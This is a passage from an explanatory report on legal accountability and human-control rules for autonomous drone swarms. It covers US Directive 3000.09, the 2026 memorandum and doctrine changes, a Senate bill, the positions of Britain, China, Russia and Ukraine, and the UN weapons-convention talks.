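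Courts have reached different verdicts on commanders who were far from their troops. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines, although he argued that American attacks had broken his communications. In 2018 judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal, partly because the trial court had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do about his troops in another country.

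The commander of a drone swarm can decide in advance exactly what every drone will do if jamming cuts its link, which neither man could do with soldiers. If the drones were set to keep searching for targets after losing contact, the commander can't use the lost link as an excuse for what they did next.

### Answering for the choice to deploy

That suggests treating the machine as a weapon and examining the commander's own decisions. Someone who fires inaccurate rockets into a crowded town is responsible for firing them, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a separate crime by the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue that deploying an autonomous system always involves a chain of human decisions, and therefore a chain of responsibility.

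DiNapoli shows how to follow that chain. A commander orders a drone to target a man of 30 to 40 in a blue hat within a small area, but it kills a civilian. If many men there fitted the description, or the real target wasn't wearing a hat, the main responsibility lies with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone confused yellow with blue, the main responsibility may lie with the people who designed and tested the drone.

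The reassigned strike doesn't fit either explanation, because the order was accurate and every drone worked as its designers intended. The mistake was in the rule for combining them, which ignored the reasons for the approval. Responsibility should therefore fall on whoever accepted that rule for this mission. In many armies it may be unclear who that was, so the commander should have to name that person before launch.

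Someone always decides to deploy the weapon, but that decision may have been reasonable. Suppose tests show that a group of machines makes a wrong strike in one mission out of 1,000, and that this is better than the available alternatives. Over 5,000 missions, it will make about five wrong strikes. No commander was reckless in ordering those missions, so a criminal court may have nobody to convict, even though an official accepted the error rate and could have predicted roughly how many strikes would go wrong.

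States can fill much of this gap, because a state can owe reparation for its armed forces' unlawful acts even if no court has convicted an individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons even if no one intended them. Payment would help survivors and might persuade a government to buy better sensors or send fewer drones, but it would not give the operator more time to stop the next strike.

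## What states require of the human role

States pay reparation after people have died, but they can also set rules beforehand for their own commanders and operators, and agree on rules with other states. Officials wrote most of these rules with one weapon and its user in mind, so it isn't always clear how they apply to thirty machines that divide the work.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the main American rules. It covers both semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

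American policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons either, contrary to many news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Human judgement means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which doesn't have to involve manual control. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of war and even between functions of the same weapon.

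Some flexibility is reasonable, since an interceptor aimed at incoming missiles needs less supervision than a drone searching a town. But the word "appropriate" is too vague to show when an army has broken the rule. A commander who assigns forty armed drones to one reviewer can call that level of judgement appropriate, because the directive sets no limit on the number of drones per reviewer.

Other clauses are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues. Suppose an operator approves a strike before minute 6, the enemy shoots down the drone, and the drone that takes over can't arrive until minute 9. Under this clause the second drone has to turn away or ask. If jamming prevents it from asking, it has to turn away. The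 evacuation vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story, which exceeded its limit when nobody answered the radio, would have broken the rule if it had been armed. (The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles.)

The clause works only for intentions that someone has turned into limits. If an operator wants a strike finished before a school lets out but never enters a time, the drones have no deadline to check.

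The directive also requires a display that shows operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. For a coordinating group, the display should warn that the drones may exchange targets. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", so testing each drone alone isn't enough. But the directive doesn't specify how many tests are enough. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", so somebody in the Pentagon has to accept an error rate before the first mission.

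### Which weapons get a senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Lawyers review it at both stages. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review if there is an urgent military need.

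Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous attack
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction to equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

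The first exemption matters most for task allocation. Drones that use an auction to divide three target lorries among themselves still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the lorries. An army could therefore put the auction software, including its rule for reassigning strikes, into service without the senior review, though ordinary testing and legal review would still apply. The senior review becomes necessary once the drones can attack vehicles that no operator selected.

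The exemptions for defence depend on what counts as supervision. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. In the earlier example, an operator had 15 seconds to judge ten simultaneous attacks but needed 114. A button that stops everything might satisfy the wording of the requirement, but the operator would have little chance of knowing in time that it was needed.

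Some weapons, such as the Altius drone, can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how an army chooses to use them. Anduril, the American arms company that makes the Altius, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive partly accounts for this flexibility by requiring commanders to get approval before using a weapon in an autonomous way that the exemptions don't cover.

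Outsiders know little about how strict the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department has still said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress now requires notice of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore learn more about the reviews, but the public may not.

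An audit published in October 2026 suggests that written guidance doesn't always reach the people building the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon office that manages education on these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

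Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles are set out only in a memo. But Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be monitored after deployment, so it would be worrying if anyone building one answered "don't know".

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. There is no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so outsiders can't tell what it changes. The law gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive and explain it, so Congress could be told of an update without a public announcement.

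The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that respect the chain of command. It defines that chain as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish "a lawful objective". By this definition, a drone that passes a task to another drone isn't a link in the chain. The operator is the last link, and the definition excludes unlawful objectives.

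The memorandum also bears on machine refusal, because it requires officials to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. This plainly rules out a remote off switch controlled by the manufacturer. It is less clear whether it rules out a model that declines certain tasks because of how the company trained it. The memorandum seems to allow a limit that the army itself ordered, such as a ban on firing near a marked clinic.

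Writers have called for different things from the unfinished update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as one weapon system. That would suit a group of machines in which one drone finds a lorry, a second ranks it and a third attacks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece, argues for hardcoding human control instead of refining definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that 90 days might be too short to analyse the danger to American troops. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might trigger such accidents by manipulating systems the army had fielded in a hurry.

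### AI that starts and people who monitor

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

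The doctrine's wording doesn't quite fit the usual distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop". If software proposes a strike and a person approves it, the software has initiated the action, but the human is still in the loop. "Monitoring", however, suggests a human who is only on the loop.

Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. But the official's promise goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after review, and a statement to a journalist doesn't bind a commander. The statement also doesn't define "critical". An officer could regard the choice of a target as critical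 and the choice of a replacement drone as a technical detail, even if the replacement carries a bigger bomb.

The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. It also holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. An auction among coordinating drones can move a strike from, say, minute 4 to minute 9, which leaves the commander responsible for a time that no person chose.

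### The new command and the defence bill

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems for all American forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability.

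The command is still a plan. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may need new legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't mention human judgement, though a mission statement needn't repeat rules that already apply. The practical influence on human judgement may come through staffing. The memo required Project Agincourt to give the services instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December. If the services train too few people, one reviewer may have to oversee forty drones, even if lawyers have defined "appropriate" well.

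Congress has considered writing the human role into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what the systems would need:

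- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to consider such issues when it updates the directive. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate clauses would pass, and they will have no legal force unless the final bill keeps them.

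The records would be especially useful for groups, because investigators could see which drone took over a target and what information it had. Manual control is harder to apply to a group, because one person can take over one drone out of thirty but can't fly all thirty at once. A stop command to the whole group would be a more realistic fail-safe, though it would also need a working link.

### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

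The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. That involvement could be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. A British operator who draws a boundary around a wood and lists the types of vehicle to attack might therefore satisfy the policy without seeing any of the targets. As in the American directive, how much involvement is enough depends largely on the context.

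China's position sounds much stricter, but a ban based on it would prohibit very little. In papers for the UN talks, China distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it defined as lethal, able to carry out their whole task without human intervention, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A swarm with a stop command would fall outside the definition, even if jamming usually blocked the command.

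China considers an autonomous weapon acceptable only if people keep it under control and can suspend it at any time. Three drones that a jammer has cut off from their operator don't meet these conditions, but they don't fit China's category of unacceptable weapons either if they can tell a tank from a bus. Loss of contact with the operator, the most common problem with coordinating groups, can therefore leave weapons in neither category.

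Russia says existing law is sufficient and each state should choose its own form of human control. Its 2022 paper for the talks gives examples, including limits on targets, time and area, and a means of deactivating the weapon. Such limits could make an attack safer if Russian commanders set them carefully. But if every state chooses its own form of control, one state can hardly show that another's is inadequate.

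Ukraine has endorsed a non-binding American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which had 58 supporters by November 2024. The declaration includes safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't include a requirement that a person approve each strike. If Ukrainian units did cut the links to their own drones near Chasiv Yar in 2024, as a developer claims, they gave up the most obvious form of that safeguard. Ukraine has a stronger reason than most countries to cut those links, since a drone that needs its operator is useless wherever Russian jamming works.

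All four governments can therefore claim to support human control while disagreeing about whether it requires a working link.

### The talks under the Convention

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus. A formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017.

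In 2023 the experts agreed on several ways for states to comply with the laws of war when using such weapons. These included limiting the types of target, limiting the duration, area and scale of an operation, and training and instructing the operators. Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term that campaigners and many other governments prefer. Both sides can accept the phrase because each can emphasise the word it prefers. The phrase doesn't settle whether an operator who sets the limits and then loses contact has exercised enough control.

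The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the parties' review conference in November 2026, but left its legal nature open (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The conference was supposed to build on that. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked beforehand whether it would be another missed opportunity.

The UN talks ended at 4:45 a.m. on a Saturday, after Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international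 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, A News reports.

Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Convention has 128 parties. But under consensus rules a majority can't overrule a determined opponent, and the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules within a short time. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters can pass a resolution more easily there, though a resolution doesn't bind any state to a treaty.

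### The case for a treaty and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its statement during the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots wants similar bans, including one on weapons that people can't meaningfully control. Both organisations argue that the weapons are spreading faster than diplomacy is advancing. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals may obtain weapons that hunt people unless states prohibit them.

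A ban on unpredictable weapons could affect coordinating machines more than any other proposal would. The planners of the Perdix test could predict which block of air the drones would stay in, but not each drone's path. A group inside a boundary could be allowed if "predictable" means that the commander knows the area, the time and the kinds of target, but hardly any group that reassigns its own targets could be allowed if it means knowing which vehicle each drone will hit and when.

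The United States argued in 2018 that automatic targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may well be true of some weapons, but a treaty could allow those. Verification is a harder problem. If a permitted drone differs from a prohibited one only by a software setting, inspectors who examine it can't know which setting its owner will use later, so a government that expects its enemy to cheat has a reason not to sign.

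Supporters can answer that treaties influence what armies buy and what companies sell even when nobody can check every weapon. In 1997, governments frustrated with this Convention's limited rules on mines negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could come sooner than one that requires consensus, but probably without the countries furthest ahead in building swarms.

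### Applying the texts to a group

If an operator sends ten drones to destroy rocket launchers in a wood, the main public texts require rather little of the operator once the drones have left.

| | What a person has to judge | What happens if another drone takes over a strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | For semi-autonomous weapons, the target or a specific group of targets; for autonomous ones, whatever is "appropriate" | The drone must stay within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask |
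| **Senate committee's bill** | An "appropriate" amount, with a person supervising and able to intervene | The system keeps records of how it selected targets |
| **British policy of 2022** | Whatever the context requires, possibly only the operating limits | No specific rule |
| **Experts' conclusions of 2023** | Types of target, and the duration, area and scale of the operation | No specific rule |

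None of these texts requires a person to judge every strike. The American rule on semi-autonomous weapons comes closest, because a person must have selected, for example, particular rocket launchers and not just rocket launchers as a type. An army that finds this too slow can seek approval for an autonomous weapon instead.

Even the American rule is unclear when the target changes after approval. If a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive, as in the Just Security scenario, the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may attack the tanks one by one. A simple amendment could require a new approval whenever the group of targets has split up, or after a fixed number of minutes. It could also list the changes that need a new decision when one drone replaces another, such as a later arrival, a larger warhead or a different route that passes over houses.

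The experts' limit on scale would be particularly helpful for groups, since it could cap the total number of strikes. Jamming may prevent anyone from counting the whole group's strikes, but designers could allow each of the ten drones at most one strike, which keeps the total to no more than ten even if the drones cannot communicate with each other.

The directive comes close to requiring machine refusal, though it doesn't use the word. A drone that can't finish its task within fixed limits must stop or ask for confirmation. The drone has no general duty to question an order that is unlawful from the start.

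The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the laws of war, but it contains no procedure for an operator to refuse an order that they think breaks those laws. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, and they could use that requirement to make every operator practise stopping an attack that the commander wants to continue.
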